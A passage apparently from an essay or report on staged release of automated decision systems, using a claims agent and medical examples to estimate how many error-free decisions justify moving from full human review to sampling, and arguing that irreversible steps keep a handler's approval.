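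How much a firm can learn this way depends on how many decisions its system makes. A system that makes 1,250 decisions without an error in a pilot could still have an error rate of 0.24%, which would mean 24 wrong decisions a day at the claims agent's volume. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 decisions without an error. The claims agent makes that many in three days, so 104 reviewers could check them for about £75,000. A hospital that uses a system 20 times a day would need more than four years to reach 30,000.

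Even a long clean record may mean that reviewers missed errors, and it goes out of date when the system or the claims change. After a material update, the firm should return to full review, at least for the decisions the update could affect.

Staged release therefore narrows the gap for irreversible decisions but does not close it. Once sampling begins, any remaining error will reach someone before a human sees it. How often that is tolerable depends on the harm and on how well people would do the same task. A rigorous trial such as IDx-DR's can therefore justify more autonomy than a first month without reported problems. The claims agent could reasonably move from full review to sampling for small payments, but it should still need a handler's approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as reporting someone to a fraud database.
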